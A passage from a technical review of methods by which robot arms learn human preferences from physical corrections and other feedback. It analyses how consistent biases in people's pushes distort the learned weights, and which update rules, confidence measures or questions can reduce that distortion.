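When both weights were wrong, the one-at-a-time robot did better on every measure of its final learned objective. Its final path also had lower regret in this task, but not in the task with one wrong weight. The update rule had a clear overall effect on how closely the final weights matched the true ones (F(1,81) = 29.86, p < 0.0001), and the size of this effect depended on the task (F = 13.07, p < 0.01). The average match during learning showed the same pattern.

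When only the table distance was wrong, the one-at-a-time robot preserved the cup's angle, as intended. Its angle error was smaller than the all-at-once robot's in both tasks (F = 11.30, p < 0.01). But it learned the table distance less accurately, even though that was the only feature participants were meant to teach.

This result seems odd at first because the rule assumes that people want to change one feature, yet it did worse on the target feature in the task where that was true. Losey and colleagues suggest that one-at-a-time learning helps more as the teaching task gets more complex, but they don't identify a mechanism.

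The arithmetic above suggests a possible explanation. When a push meant to correct height tilts the cup more than it lowers it, the one-at-a-time robot updates only the angle weight and learns nothing about height. The all-at-once robot learns something about height from every push. In the first task, only one weight needs to change, so each misdirected update is a missed chance to improve it, and the trip may end before the person can make up the lost progress. In the second task, both weights need to change, so an update to the unintended feature may still help. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a test would require a record of which feature the robot chose after each push.

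### How much of the improvement is real

Updates in the wrong direction were much rarer with the one-at-a-time rule, both for the cup weight (F(1,81) = 44.91) and for the table weight (F = 22.02; both p < 0.0001). This seems to be direct evidence that the rule reduces accidental learning, and Ngui and colleagues credit the 2018 paper with showing that it does.

Some of this drop was bound to happen, though, because Losey and colleagues counted wrong updates rather than the share of updates that were wrong. The all-at-once robot changes both weights on nearly every push, while the one-at-a-time robot changes one. The one-at-a-time robot therefore makes about half as many updates from the same number of pushes, and would make fewer wrong ones even if it chose the weight at random. The distance the weights travelled (F = 26.82, p < 0.0001) has the same problem. A push of (0.3, 0.2) moves the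 all-at-once weights by 0.36 and the one-at-a-time weights by 0.3, whatever the person wanted.

Losey and colleagues define the match between the weights as the dot product of the true and learned weights. This measure has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't reflect accidental learning about a feature whose true weight is zero. In the coffee example, where the true weights are (0.5, 0), the match is 0.15 whether the learned weights are (0.3, 0) or (0.3, 0.2).

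The final errors in angle and height are the most trustworthy results, because they compare the path the robot learned with the path it should have learned. They support the rule in three of four cases.

The p-values also call for some caution. The 81 degrees of freedom fit 96 separate trials, but those trials came from only 12 people. The analysis allowed for some people doing better than others overall, but it doesn't seem to have allowed for some gaining more than others from a particular rule. That would make the results look more certain than they are, though the strongest effects would probably survive a stricter test.

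Better learning also didn't clearly improve the path the arm actually followed, since the rules produced similar regret for that path across the two tasks. The path includes the part before the robot had learned much, and people were physically steering the arm for some of it, so good final weights had limited time to affect it.

On the questionnaire, participants rated the one-at-a-time robot better at updating only what they meant to change (F(1,33) = 5.09, p = 0.031). The difference in reported undoing, mentioned earlier, was also significant (F = 10.35, p < 0.01). Participants didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching the one-at-a-time robot, and they didn't find its mistakes significantly easier or harder to undo.

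### People who knew the rule

The researchers told participants which features the robot knew about, which of the two rules it was using, and how the rules differed, so that they wouldn't spend the trials working out how the robot learned. The researchers did not tell anyone to correct one thing at a time.

Participants could easily have drawn that conclusion themselves. Someone who knows that the robot will learn only from the largest change has a reason to make one large, clean change and leave the angle for the next push. If they did, part of the benefit came from better teaching, and people who didn't know the rule would benefit less. In the abstract of the 2018 paper, reprinted in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), the researchers describe the method as helping "the human-robot team" to focus on one feature at a time, and the study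 measures how well that team performs. To find out how much the update rule itself contributes, one could record people's pushes without telling them the rule and run both updates on the first push of each trial. Later pushes would not be comparable, because the two robots would be following different paths.

Knowing the rule could also have biased participants' answers to the questionnaire. Someone who has just learned that one robot changes only one thing per push may well report that it left other things unchanged.

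The features were few and easy to understand, as Losey and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had at most two weights to correct, for height and angle, and anyone can see whether a cup is too high or tilted. A household robot might have dozens of features, some of which mean nothing to the person pushing it. It would update the intended feature only if that feature changed more than every other one. Suppose the intended change is 0.2, and ten other features have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. At least one of them will change more than the intended feature on about 37% of pushes. The all-at-once robot would also do badly, because it would learn from all ten errors on every push, so it isn't obvious which rule would do better.

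Counting updates in the wrong direction can't show whether participants' pushes had a consistent bias. This matters because updating one feature at a time can only delay the effect of such a bias. The study's data might settle the question. In the first task, the cup's angle was right from the start, so any change a participant's first push made to it was unintended. Averaging those signed changes would show whether people tend to tilt the cup in the same direction.

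## Weighing corrections by confidence and redesigning the update rule

The one-at-a-time update applies either all of a feature's change or none of it, even when the evidence barely favours one feature over another. A robot could instead learn a lot from a clear push and a little from an ambiguous one, but it would need a way to measure how ambiguous each push is.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) bases such a measure on effort. People generally don't push harder than they need to, so if a much smaller push would have lowered the cup just as far, the person probably had something other than the cup's height in mind. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to full demonstrations and calls it situational confidence.

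### Measuring wasted effort

The update rule relies on a model of the human in which a number called beta sets how much more likely the person is to make a better push than a worse one. When beta is zero, the person pushes at random, and as it grows, they come closer to pushing perfectly. Most methods fix beta in advance. Bobu and colleagues' robot instead estimates beta from each push and treats a low value as a sign that its features explain the push poorly.

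Let u be the push, and let u* be the smallest push that would have produced the same feature change. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of beta is approximately

(k / 2) × log(beta) − beta × lambda × (|u|² − |u*|²)

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and lambda sets how much effort counts. The first term favours a high beta. The second favours a low one if the person wasted effort. The two balance at

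beta = k / (2 × lambda × (|u|² − |u*|²))

Suppose the person pushes the cup with a force of 3 down and 1 toward themselves, with k = 2 and lambda = 1. For simplicity, assume the downward force changes only the table feature and the sideways force changes only the person feature. No smaller push would have produced both changes, so if the robot tried to explain them together, u* would equal u, beta would be infinite, and the robot would treat the sideways force as entirely deliberate.

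Bobu and colleagues therefore compute beta separately for each feature, because people tend to accidentally change more than one. For the table feature, the smallest sufficient push is 3 straight down, so beta is 2 / (2 × (10 − 9)) = 1. For the person feature, the smallest sufficient push is 1 straight toward the person, so beta is 2 / (2 × (10 − 1)), or about 0.11.

| Force down | Force toward the person | beta for the table | beta for the person |
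| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 11 |

In this example, each beta is 1 divided by the square of the other part of the push. The robot's confidence that the person wants the cup closer depends on how hard they pressed down, not on how far they leaned. When the lean matches the intended push, the two betas are equal. If the lean stays at 1 while the person presses more gently, the robot becomes more confident about the lean than about the height.

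Gentle pushes also get high betas in general. The push in the last row of the table has the same direction as the one in the first row but a tenth of the force, and both its betas are 100 times as high. A gentle push does less harm because it changes the features less, but a constant lean makes up a larger share of it.

The measure can also detect a bias that comes from the arm. In the two-jointed arm described earlier, a push straight down turned both joints equally and carried the cup toward the person. Turning both joints equally takes the least effort to lower the cup that far, so beta for the table is infinite. Turning the base joint alone would have brought the cup just as close to the person with less effort, so beta for the person is finite.

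### Turning confidence into a smaller step

To interpret a beta, the robot needs examples. Bobu and colleagues told people which feature to correct, computed beta for their pushes, and fitted one curve to the pushes that the robot's features could explain and another to the rest. They fitted separate curves for each feature. The robot compares the two curves at the beta of a new push to find the probability that the push is well explained. The update for feature i then becomes

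new theta_i = old theta_i + alpha × s_i × (Phi_i of the intended path − Phi_i of the robot's own path)

where s_i lies between 0 and 1 and rises with that probability. If s is 1 for every feature, this is the all-at-once update, and if s is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push. The factor also tends to rise with the size of the feature change, because the method models the changes in a poorly explained push as small random scatter. A large lean therefore weakens the protection.

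Scaling each feature's update by its own factor s can help a lot when a push's unintended effect is a fixed share of its intended effect. In an earlier example, the person giving corrections cared only about height, and each push raised the person count by half as much as the table count. The robot that updated all its weights at once ended with 0.5 for the table and 0.25 for the person. If s were 1 for the table and 0.1 for the person, those weights would be 0.5 and 0.025.

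A constant lean is harder to remove. In the earlier model of someone who resists the drift, the person weight settled at about 0.33, where the lean and the deliberate resistance in each push cancelled. Multiplying every change in that weight by s slows its approach to this value, as a lower learning rate would, but doesn't change the value itself. However, the person may be satisfied with the cup's height and stop pushing long before the weight settles. If they make a separate, clean push away from their body, the robot will learn from it at nearly full strength, so accidental learning should also be quicker to undo.

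### A method for features the robot lacks

Bobu and colleagues designed situational confidence for corrections about features the robot lacks, which is a different problem from the lean. In their 2018 example, a person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also brings the cup nearer the table, so a robot with the ordinary update learns to carry it lower. With situational confidence, the robot can recognise that the push would be an inefficient way to ask for a lower cup, and so it can leave its table weight unchanged. The push around the vase, one of the earlier hard cases, is the same kind of problem.

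The method may still be useful when the robot has all the relevant features, because each beta depends on only one feature. In the push of 3 down and 1 toward the person, beta for the person is 0.11 whether or not the robot has a table feature. So evidence about missing features partly applies to leans.

Some of that evidence comes from demonstrations, in which people guide the arm through the whole task. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to move a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot could represent only objectives involving efficiency, the table and a laptop. In one version of the task, it correctly had low confidence in all of them. In another, with a different starting arrangement, some people's paths also stayed clear of the laptop. The robot inferred from one of these paths, with high confidence, that the person wanted to avoid the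 laptop.

The learner's confidence was lower when it combined all 12 demonstrations, because other people had ignored the laptop. More data helped only because people's paths differed. If everyone had avoided the laptop, no demonstration would have counted against the mistake, and the same is true of any bias that everyone shares.

A shared habit did less harm when it didn't resemble a preference the robot could represent. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's model predicted that they would lower it to the table immediately and keep it there. The robot was uncertain about the objective after one such demonstration, but it inferred the right one with reasonably high confidence from all 12.

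Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of the human. The model of the human is wrong when a person's pushes are biased. A low beta is a reason for the robot to learn less from a push, but it doesn't give the size of the bias, so the robot can't subtract it.

### Testing confidence on real pushes

For the case study on corrections, Bobu and colleagues recruited another 12 people and asked each to correct a single feature: the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The person intervened once in each run, and the robot didn't learn from the corrections. The researchers then computed what beta would have been if the robot had known about various subsets of the features.

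Beta was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature the person was correcting (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). When the robot didn't know that feature, beta was usually close to zero, but the correction still changed the robot's other features enough to cause substantial accidental learning under the ordinary update.

A difference in averages doesn't show how reliably the robot can judge a single push. Whether a push was well explained accounts for only about 2% of the variation in beta that other factors don't explain (calculated from an F of 9.91 with 521 degrees of freedom). This figure may understate how useful beta is, because a few nearly effortless pushes with enormous betas can dominate the variation. But well-explained pushes had a wide range of betas, so the robot will probably discount some deliberate corrections.

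Bobu and colleagues then had 12 people, 10 of them with technical backgrounds, teach one robot that estimated beta and another that used the ordinary update. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature that needed correcting. In those tasks, the researchers also told participants to correct any unwanted changes that resulted. Unlike in the study of the one-at-a-time update, participants didn't know how the robots learned, so they couldn't adapt their teaching to the rule.

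When the robot lacked the feature, estimating beta significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001) and the total distance the weights moved (p = 0.0025). When it had the feature, neither measure differed significantly (p = 0.9991 for regret). Participants also reported less accidental learning with situational confidence (F = 9.15, p = 0.0046). The degrees of freedom given for that test don't match the p-value, but the result would be significant at the 5% level either way.

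This is fairly strong evidence that the method limits the damage from a missing feature. Bobu and colleagues hoped to find no difference when the robot had the feature, because they wanted to show that extra caution does no harm. For the problem of leans, however, this means the study found no benefit when the robot knew what the person was trying to correct.

### Training a rule on imperfect people

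Mehta and colleagues let a neural network redesign the update. Their method, StROL, keeps the original update direction, g, and adds a correction, h, that the network computes from the push, the robot's current estimate and the state of the task. They train the network before the robot meets anyone, by minimising

sum over simulated pushes of alpha² × |g + h|² − 2 × alpha × (e · (g + h))

where e is the remaining error in the weights. This is the earlier test of whether a push helps, turned into a score. Each term is the change in squared distance from the true weights, so more negative is better.

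In the coffee example, with a learning rate of 1, the first push of (0.3, 0.2) scores −0.17 under the original rule. A correction of (0.2, −0.2) would take the robot straight to the true weights of (0.5, 0) and lower the score to −0.25, the best possible. Mehta and colleagues limit the correction to the length of the original update so that it can't overpower that update, and this correction is within the limit.

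But the network doesn't have access to the true weights after training, so it has to make the same update for someone who pushes this way because they want the cup both low and close. The update that scores best is a step toward the average of the true weights among all the simulated people who would have pushed that way. What the network learns therefore depends heavily on which simulated people are included in training.

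The designer has to supply the prior over preferences and the human model. The training program draws true weights from the prior, finds the push that would best teach them, and adds random errors and a bias. In their main experiments, Mehta and colleagues set the bias to zero during training, so the network was never trained on consistently biased pushes.

### How a prior can hide a lean

A network trained this way can still discount a lean if the prior rules out the preference the lean imitates. Suppose a person's true weight on closeness is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and a push measures it with random error of standard deviation 0.25. Someone with a true weight of 0 leans enough to produce a reading of 0.2. The ideal estimate is about 0.01, because a person with a weight of 1 would hardly ever produce a reading that low. If all weights were equally likely beforehand, the estimate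 would be 0.2, which treats the whole lean as a preference.

The same prior makes a big lean worse. A reading of 0.6 is closer to 1 than to 0, so the ideal estimate rises to about 0.83. The prior also works badly for anyone whose true weight is 0.2, since the robot will treat their preference as an error. Mehta and colleagues warn that a strong correction term can prevent people from teaching preferences that the designer didn't expect.

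*Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (Losey, 2025), a review of work from Losey's laboratory, describes using priors to limit the behaviours a robot can learn. Losey's example is that a robot shouldn't learn to collide with obstacles. Nearly everyone would accept that restriction, but it is harder to justify a prior that rules out a preference some people have, such as liking their coffee close.

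### How StROL performed

Mehta and colleagues first tested StROL with simulated people. In a driving task, a robot car had to work out whether each of 250 simulated drivers behind it wanted to change lanes and pass, or keep following. In a second task, 100 simulated people corrected a robot arm for five timesteps, guiding it toward a plate and away from a cup, or the reverse. In both tasks, the prior had two peaks, one for each likely preference.

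The table below gives average results from the project's code repository, VT-Collab's *StROL RAL*. The driving scores are errors in the learned weights, the arm scores are regret, and lower is better for both. Noise and bias are given as percentages of the largest possible action.

| Test | All-at-once | One-at-a-time | Situational confidence | StROL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving, same conditions as training | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
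| Driving, no noise or bias | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Driving, 50% noise and 50% bias | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Arm, same conditions as training | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Arm, no noise or bias | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arm, 50% noise and 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Arm, preferences not matching the prior | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

StROL did best when people behaved as they had in training. In the driving task, its advantage shrank as noise and bias grew, and at 50% of each it was no longer significantly better than the all-at-once update or situational confidence. In the arm task, it was still clearly better at those levels. When people's preferences didn't match the prior, it did about as well as the other rules in both tasks.

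Much of StROL's advantage seems to come from its use of the whole prior. In the rows with no noise or bias, every simulated person pushed perfectly, so there were no bad pushes to resist, yet StROL's error in the driving task was still little more than half that of the all-at-once update. The other rules started from the prior's average but couldn't use its two peaks. A fairer comparison would have given them the whole prior, for example by moving their final estimate to the nearest likely preference.

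The original update rule was also important to the method. When Mehta and colleagues had the network learn a complete rule from scratch, the learned rule's regret in the arm task was 3.69 under training conditions, far higher than for any rule in the table.

These tests increased noise and bias together, so they can't show how StROL handles a consistent bias alone. VT-Collab describes a more relevant test in the arm task, which used a uniform prior and trained the network on simulated people who all had a consistent bias of 25%. When tested with people who had both a consistent bias and random errors, the network had lower regret than any of the other rules. So StROL can learn to compensate for a consistent bias even without a helpful prior, if the designer knows about the bias and includes it in training. This is a more flexible version of measuring the bias and subtracting it, but it still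 requires someone to measure the bias first.

In the study with real people, 12 participants taught a robot arm to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher. Each taught three tasks with each of three update rules. Two of the tasks were in StROL's prior, and the third, keeping away from every object, was not. The network had again trained on people with random errors and no bias.

| Rule | Average regret | Average correction time |
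| --- | --- | --- |
| One-at-a-time | 4.90 | 2.50 seconds |
| Situational confidence | 2.42 | 2.22 seconds |
| StROL | 1.03 | 1.38 seconds |

StROL had significantly lower regret and correction time than the other two rules, and participants found it more intuitive to teach. This is encouraging because the participants presumably had ordinary human biases. But two of the three tasks were already in the robot's prior, which gave it a considerable advantage, and the study didn't measure whether anyone's pushes were biased.

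The results also give some support to situational confidence when the robot has all the relevant features. With real people, its average regret was about half that of the one-at-a-time update. In the arm simulation with strong noise and bias, its average regret was well below that of the all-at-once update. Neither result separates the effect of consistent bias from that of random errors.

### Reading several pushes together

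A single push may be ambiguous in a way that a series of pushes is not. Li and colleagues score each candidate objective by how well it explains the whole series so far:

D = sum over pushes of d^(K − t) × (reward of the path after push t) − c × (sum of the squared pushes)

Here K is the number of pushes, d sets how quickly older pushes lose importance, and c sets how much effort counts. The robot calculates how far the score of the actual pushes falls short of the highest score that any series of K pushes could have achieved under the same objective. It treats an objective as exponentially more likely the smaller this shortfall is. Finding the best series takes too long to do during the task, so the robot computes the highest scores beforehand.

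The score includes every intermediate path because people rarely want to make the robot behave terribly for a moment just to improve it later. In the grocery-bag study, this approach did far better than treating pushes separately. A third method, which used only the final path after all the corrections, fell between the two. It was right 53% of the time, because even people's final paths were imperfect.

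Li and colleagues also had 15 people steer simulated robots around a danger zone using arrow keys. Learning from the whole series of corrections was the most accurate method overall. With one robot, the final path was almost as informative, because people could fix nearly everything. With two robots that had to keep formation, the final-path method was much less accurate.

Interpreting pushes together helps when a later push corrects the side effect of an earlier one, as in the grocery-bag task. When the pushes are consistently biased, each one repeats the same side effect, so no later push corrects it.

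The effort term can make the robot more confident in the wrong objective. Suppose it is choosing between "low" and "low and close", and the person wants only a low cup. Each push contains one unit of accidental sideways force, c is 0.5, and the pushes happen to be optimal for "low and close". Someone who wanted only a low cup could have left out the sideways force, so "low" falls short of its best possible score by 0.5 per push, while "low and close" has no shortfall. The odds in favour of "low and close" are 1.6 to 1 after one push, 7.4 to 1 after four and about 148 to 1 after ten.

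If the sideways forces varied randomly in direction, the cup wouldn't steadily approach the person, and "low and close" would lose this advantage. The robot also can't learn the wrong objective unless it is on its list. Like StROL's prior, a short list can mask a consistent sideways bias, but it can also exclude what the person really wants.

A series of corrections can also reveal that none of the robot's candidate objectives fits. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that uses the directions of people's corrections to narrow down a set of possible safety preferences. If no preference in the original set matches what the person wants, the remaining set provably shrinks to nothing at the edge of the original one, and the robot can stop and report a failure. But biased corrections wouldn't necessarily trigger this report. If weights of (0.5, 0.33) fit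 all the pushes and lie well inside the set, the robot will settle on them without reporting a failure.

The robot's behaviour before a push may be cleaner evidence, because the person hasn't touched the arm yet. Wang compares moments in the robot's movement leading up to an intervention, assuming that its behaviour looked steadily worse to the person, or first better and then worse, until they stepped in. In tests on 876 corrections from 120 people, these comparisons predicted well when people would intervene. Comparing the corrected movement with the one it replaced was better for working out the person's goal, but that comparison includes any bias in the correction.

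The timing of a correction seems to help a robot infer broad goals more than small details. In earlier work on correction timing, Wang and colleagues found that knowing when a person stepped in helped a robot guess the person's goal from the start of the correction. Timing added little once the robot also knew where the person had let go and needed to identify the goal precisely. A lean that shifts the cup by a centimetre or two would be hard to detect from timing alone.

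## Asking the person for evidence other than a push

A robot can learn the sum of a preference and a lean from pushes alone, but not how much each contributes. A different kind of evidence can separate them if it doesn't contain the same lean.

The earlier Kalman filter that tracked both the weight and the lean illustrates how much other evidence can help. With a true weight of 0 and a lean of 0.2, even unlimited pushes left its estimate of the weight at 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. If the person also provides one measurement of the weight alone, perhaps by answering a question, and that measurement is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The robot then attributes the remaining 0.198 to the lean.

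If the new evidence has the same bias as the pushes, its value is 0.2 instead. A robot that assumes the evidence is unbiased then estimates a weight of 0.198, also with a standard deviation of 0.10, so it becomes confident in a preference the person doesn't have.

Researchers designed most of the methods below for ambiguous corrections, where several features change and the robot can't tell which one the person meant. More varied corrections can resolve this ambiguity but not a bias they all share, so a method can handle ambiguity well without reducing bias.

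### Teaching a feature separately

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, introduced feature traces, which let a person teach the robot a feature it lacks. To teach distance from a laptop, the person holds the arm above the laptop and moves it away until they are comfortable with the gap. The robot assumes that the feature is strongest at the start of the trace and weakens along the way. It trains a small neural network, phi, using

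P(s has a higher value than s′) = e^phi(s) / (e^phi(s) + e^phi(s′))

and adjusts the network to make this probability high whenever state s came before state s′ in a trace. Every pair of states counts as a comparison, so a single trace of 21 states supplies 210 of them. The training also pushes the starts of all traces toward one value and the ends toward another.

Four traces from an expert were enough to teach a real robot arm the table and laptop features well. A more complicated feature, which discouraged passing between two objects, needed more. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), 12 people new to the method taught three features with ten traces each. The pandemic forced the study online, so participants dragged a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were far more accurate than an untrained network's and not significantly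 worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), but all 12 had technical backgrounds.

Traces would help in the earlier vase example, but they probably wouldn't expose a lean. The robot requests traces only when its existing features explain the push poorly. The coffee robot's feature for closeness to the person explains the sideways pull perfectly, so the robot wouldn't request a trace.

Traces also teach the robot what a feature is, but not how much it matters. After the network learns the new feature, the robot uses the original push to update a weight, so an error in the push can still affect the learned reward.

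A trace can also have side effects. If every trace away from the laptop also drifts toward the person's body, the network may learn that being near the person is part of being away from the laptop. Bobu and colleagues recommend traces in many directions, which should reduce this risk. They had a similar problem when they trained on the arm's positions and orientations together. The two were so correlated that training was difficult, so they used only one or the other for each feature.

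### Moving the table instead of the cup

Ngui and colleagues propose that the person correct the scene instead of the robot. The robot replays its path while the person moves objects until the path is acceptable. Because the arm's motion is fixed, its path length, its posture, and its distance from anything the person left in place can't change.

In the coffee example, the person could raise a virtual table until the gap beneath the cup looks right. If this increases the table count by 0.3, the feature difference is exactly (0.3, 0), because neither the cup nor the person has moved. If the person's hand drifts toward their body as they lift, the table slides sideways, which doesn't change the cup's height above it. Editing the scene therefore always removes even a consistent lean for this preference.

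That is an inference from how the method works, since the experiments tested ambiguity. In the scene with a cup beside a laptop, moving the arm had misled all four models. The researchers then kept the arm's path fixed and slid the laptop away from it. This was enough for only one of the models to learn something close to the right feature. That model describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, so moving an object is equivalent to moving the gripper the opposite way. Two other models learned to avoid too wide an area, and the original feature-trace method couldn't connect the feature to the laptop at all.

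The researchers made all the edits themselves, so we don't know how accurately other people would edit a scene. Some preferences, such as how fast the arm should move, don't concern objects. Raising a real table is much harder than pushing a cup down, so the method suits a virtual scene, such as one in the extended-reality system the researchers built for recording traces.

Editing the table also won't correct a person weight that earlier pushes have already made wrong. To correct it, the person would have to edit their own position in the scene, for example by sliding a virtual chair back until the cup passes at a comfortable distance. If they leave the chair alone, the robot has some evidence that the distance is fine, but they may not have bothered to move it.

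### Saying which features matter

A person pressing the cup down could also say "keep it low". The robot could then multiply each feature's update by a mask, m, which is 1 if the words make the feature relevant and 0 if they don't:

new theta_i = old theta_i + alpha × m_i × (Phi_i of the intended path − Phi_i of the robot's own path)

With a mask of (1, 0), the push of (0.2, 0.3) on which the one-at-a-time update failed gives weights of (0.2, 0). The mask doesn't depend on the push, so it also works when the lean stays constant and the deliberate part of the push shrinks.

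*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of this for full demonstrations. A large language model reads the person's instruction and marks which parts of the robot's state are relevant, such as the positions of the gripper and the laptop. During training, the robot adds random noise to each part marked irrelevant and penalises any change this causes in the predicted reward. Deleting those parts instead worked badly when the language model chose them, because its mistakes removed information the robot needed.

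A method that used language without masks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to reach comparable performance. On a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, masks from the language model reduced regret by 44.8% compared with that method, and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%.

The quality of the mask depends on how clearly the person speaks. In the table below, precision is the share of the parts the model marked as relevant that were relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant parts that the model marked.

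| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified by a language model | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Precision matters more for accidental learning, because the robot can still learn a bias through any part wrongly marked as relevant. Even with clear instructions, about a fifth of the parts people marked were irrelevant.

The clarification step could also reintroduce the bias. If someone only says "stay close", a language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path to infer what they want to stay close to. It inferred the right meaning 76.4% of the time. But if the person means the table and their demonstration also drifts toward their body, the model could reasonably interpret the instruction as "stay close to the human". That interpretation would have the same bias as the movement, but the robot would treat it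 as separate evidence for that preference.

Masking raw positions leaves another gap. An instruction about the table keeps the gripper's position relevant, so if the person always sits in the same chair, the robot can learn to favour that side of the table without using the person's position. A mask over named features, such as closeness to the person, would not have this gap.

Language can also change the list of features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which uses a language model to turn each spoken or typed correction into up to three kinds of edit. It can add a missing feature, broaden a narrow one (from laptops to all electronics, for example), or mask an irrelevant one. In a simulated grid world that required all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A system that could only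 add features scored 0.69, one that could only mask them scored 0.83, and a language model that rewrote the whole list in one step scored 0.78.

Twelve people then typed corrections to a simulated arm over five stages. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding their intent than the add-only system (p = 0.006) and the mask-only system (p = 0.031). The researchers assigned the preferences and showed participants the desired path, so the study didn't test whether people can put their own preferences into words.

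FLEX uses a person's words to decide which features matter, and their demonstrations to decide how much. It ignores the "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop". So if someone cares how close the cup is to them, perhaps because they want it within reach but not in their lap, FLEX keeps that feature, and a bias in their demonstrations can still distort its weight.

The FLEX paper acknowledges that the language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but breaks down for personal or counterintuitive ones. Most people care how close hot coffee comes to their body, so a language model may well keep that feature even for someone who is indifferent to it, and that is the one feature the lean affects.

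### A robot that chooses what to ask

Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may pass a laptop at a different distance each time. They might not care about the distance, or they might have been too busy keeping the cup upright. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, represent this with a separate beta for each feature:

P(path) ∝ exp(sum over features of beta_i × theta_i × Phi_i)

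Here beta_i measures how reliably the person attended to feature i. If it is near zero, the path contains almost no information about theta_i, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't help.

The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with the variation among simulated people who optimised the feature and among others who ignored it. If the feature looks ignored, the robot tells the person it is uncertain how to handle that feature and requests demonstrations that focus on it. It then treats the first demonstrations as good evidence about the features that looked optimised, and the new ones as good evidence about the features it asked about.

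In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm. Participants gave three demonstrations for each task after hearing a general request, a request that followed watching the robot's attempt, or an explanation naming the feature.

The extra demonstrations improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they followed an explanation. They made it slightly worse in the other two conditions, by 0.018 after the general request and 0.016 after the robot's attempt. Without the special weighting, however, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The robot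 had told people what to focus on, so it had information about which feature they had in mind, and most of the benefit seems to have come from that information.

### Why a lean can escape the question

A consistent bias in a person's corrections could pass this test unnoticed. This is an inference from the published method, and Merker and colleagues did not test it. Their simulated people either optimised a feature or ignored it, and none had such a bias. In the study with real people, the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not involve the test for choosing a feature.

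The robot calculates the variance of a feature across n demonstrations as

variance = sum of (value − average value)² / (n − 1)

If the person brings the cup 0.2 closer in every demonstration, each value rises by 0.2 and so does the average. Each value's difference from the average stays the same, so the variance doesn't change, and the test can't measure the size of a constant bias.

Whether the robot asks about closeness depends on how much the person's movements vary around the lean. Suppose the person count has a standard deviation of 0.1 among simulated people who optimise closeness and 0.3 among those who ignore it. A real person doesn't care about closeness, but their arm takes much the same route every time, so their ten demonstrations have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the values are normally distributed and the two explanations start out equally likely, the odds are about 360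 to 1 that this person was optimising closeness. The odds would be the same for a lean of 0.2, a lean of 2 or no lean.

If the same person were clumsy, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the robot would flag the feature and ask about it. The robot would therefore ask about noise but not about bias.

Because the first demonstrations appear to optimise closeness, the robot weights them heavily as evidence about how much closeness matters. If it then asks about another feature, it gives the new demonstrations little influence over the weight on closeness, so even a perfectly clean second round would do little to correct the mistake.

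The lean would go unnoticed only if it were fairly steady. If it changed with the arm's posture or the cup's destination, demonstrations in varied scenes would spread out more and the robot might ask after all. The method's weak point is how it chooses the question, since a question about the right feature would have a good chance of exposing the lean. A person concentrating on their distance from the cup would probably stop pulling it closer by accident.

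To fix this, the robot could also ask about steady features whose average differs from what simulated people who ignore the feature would produce. A preference would also shift the average, so the robot would have to ask something like "You brought the cup closer to yourself each time. Did you mean to?" Merker and colleagues suggest a similar step as future work, in which the robot names the features it is unsure of and asks whether they matter before it requests any demonstrations.

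Questions can also introduce errors. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants kept the arm as far away as they could. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than they had been without the explanation. Someone who misreads the request may repeat the mistake in all three demonstrations, which would look the same to the robot as a consistent bias.

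### What the moment of stepping in can add

The mechanics of pushing can't distort a person's decision to step in. Wang's model, in which behaviour looks steadily worse before an intervention, predicted the time left until the intervention with an error of 0.94 seconds, averaged over several settings. The error was 1.18 seconds for a model trained to prefer the corrected movement over the one it replaced. Combining the two kinds of evidence did not significantly improve on the better single kind for predicting interventions or inferring goals.

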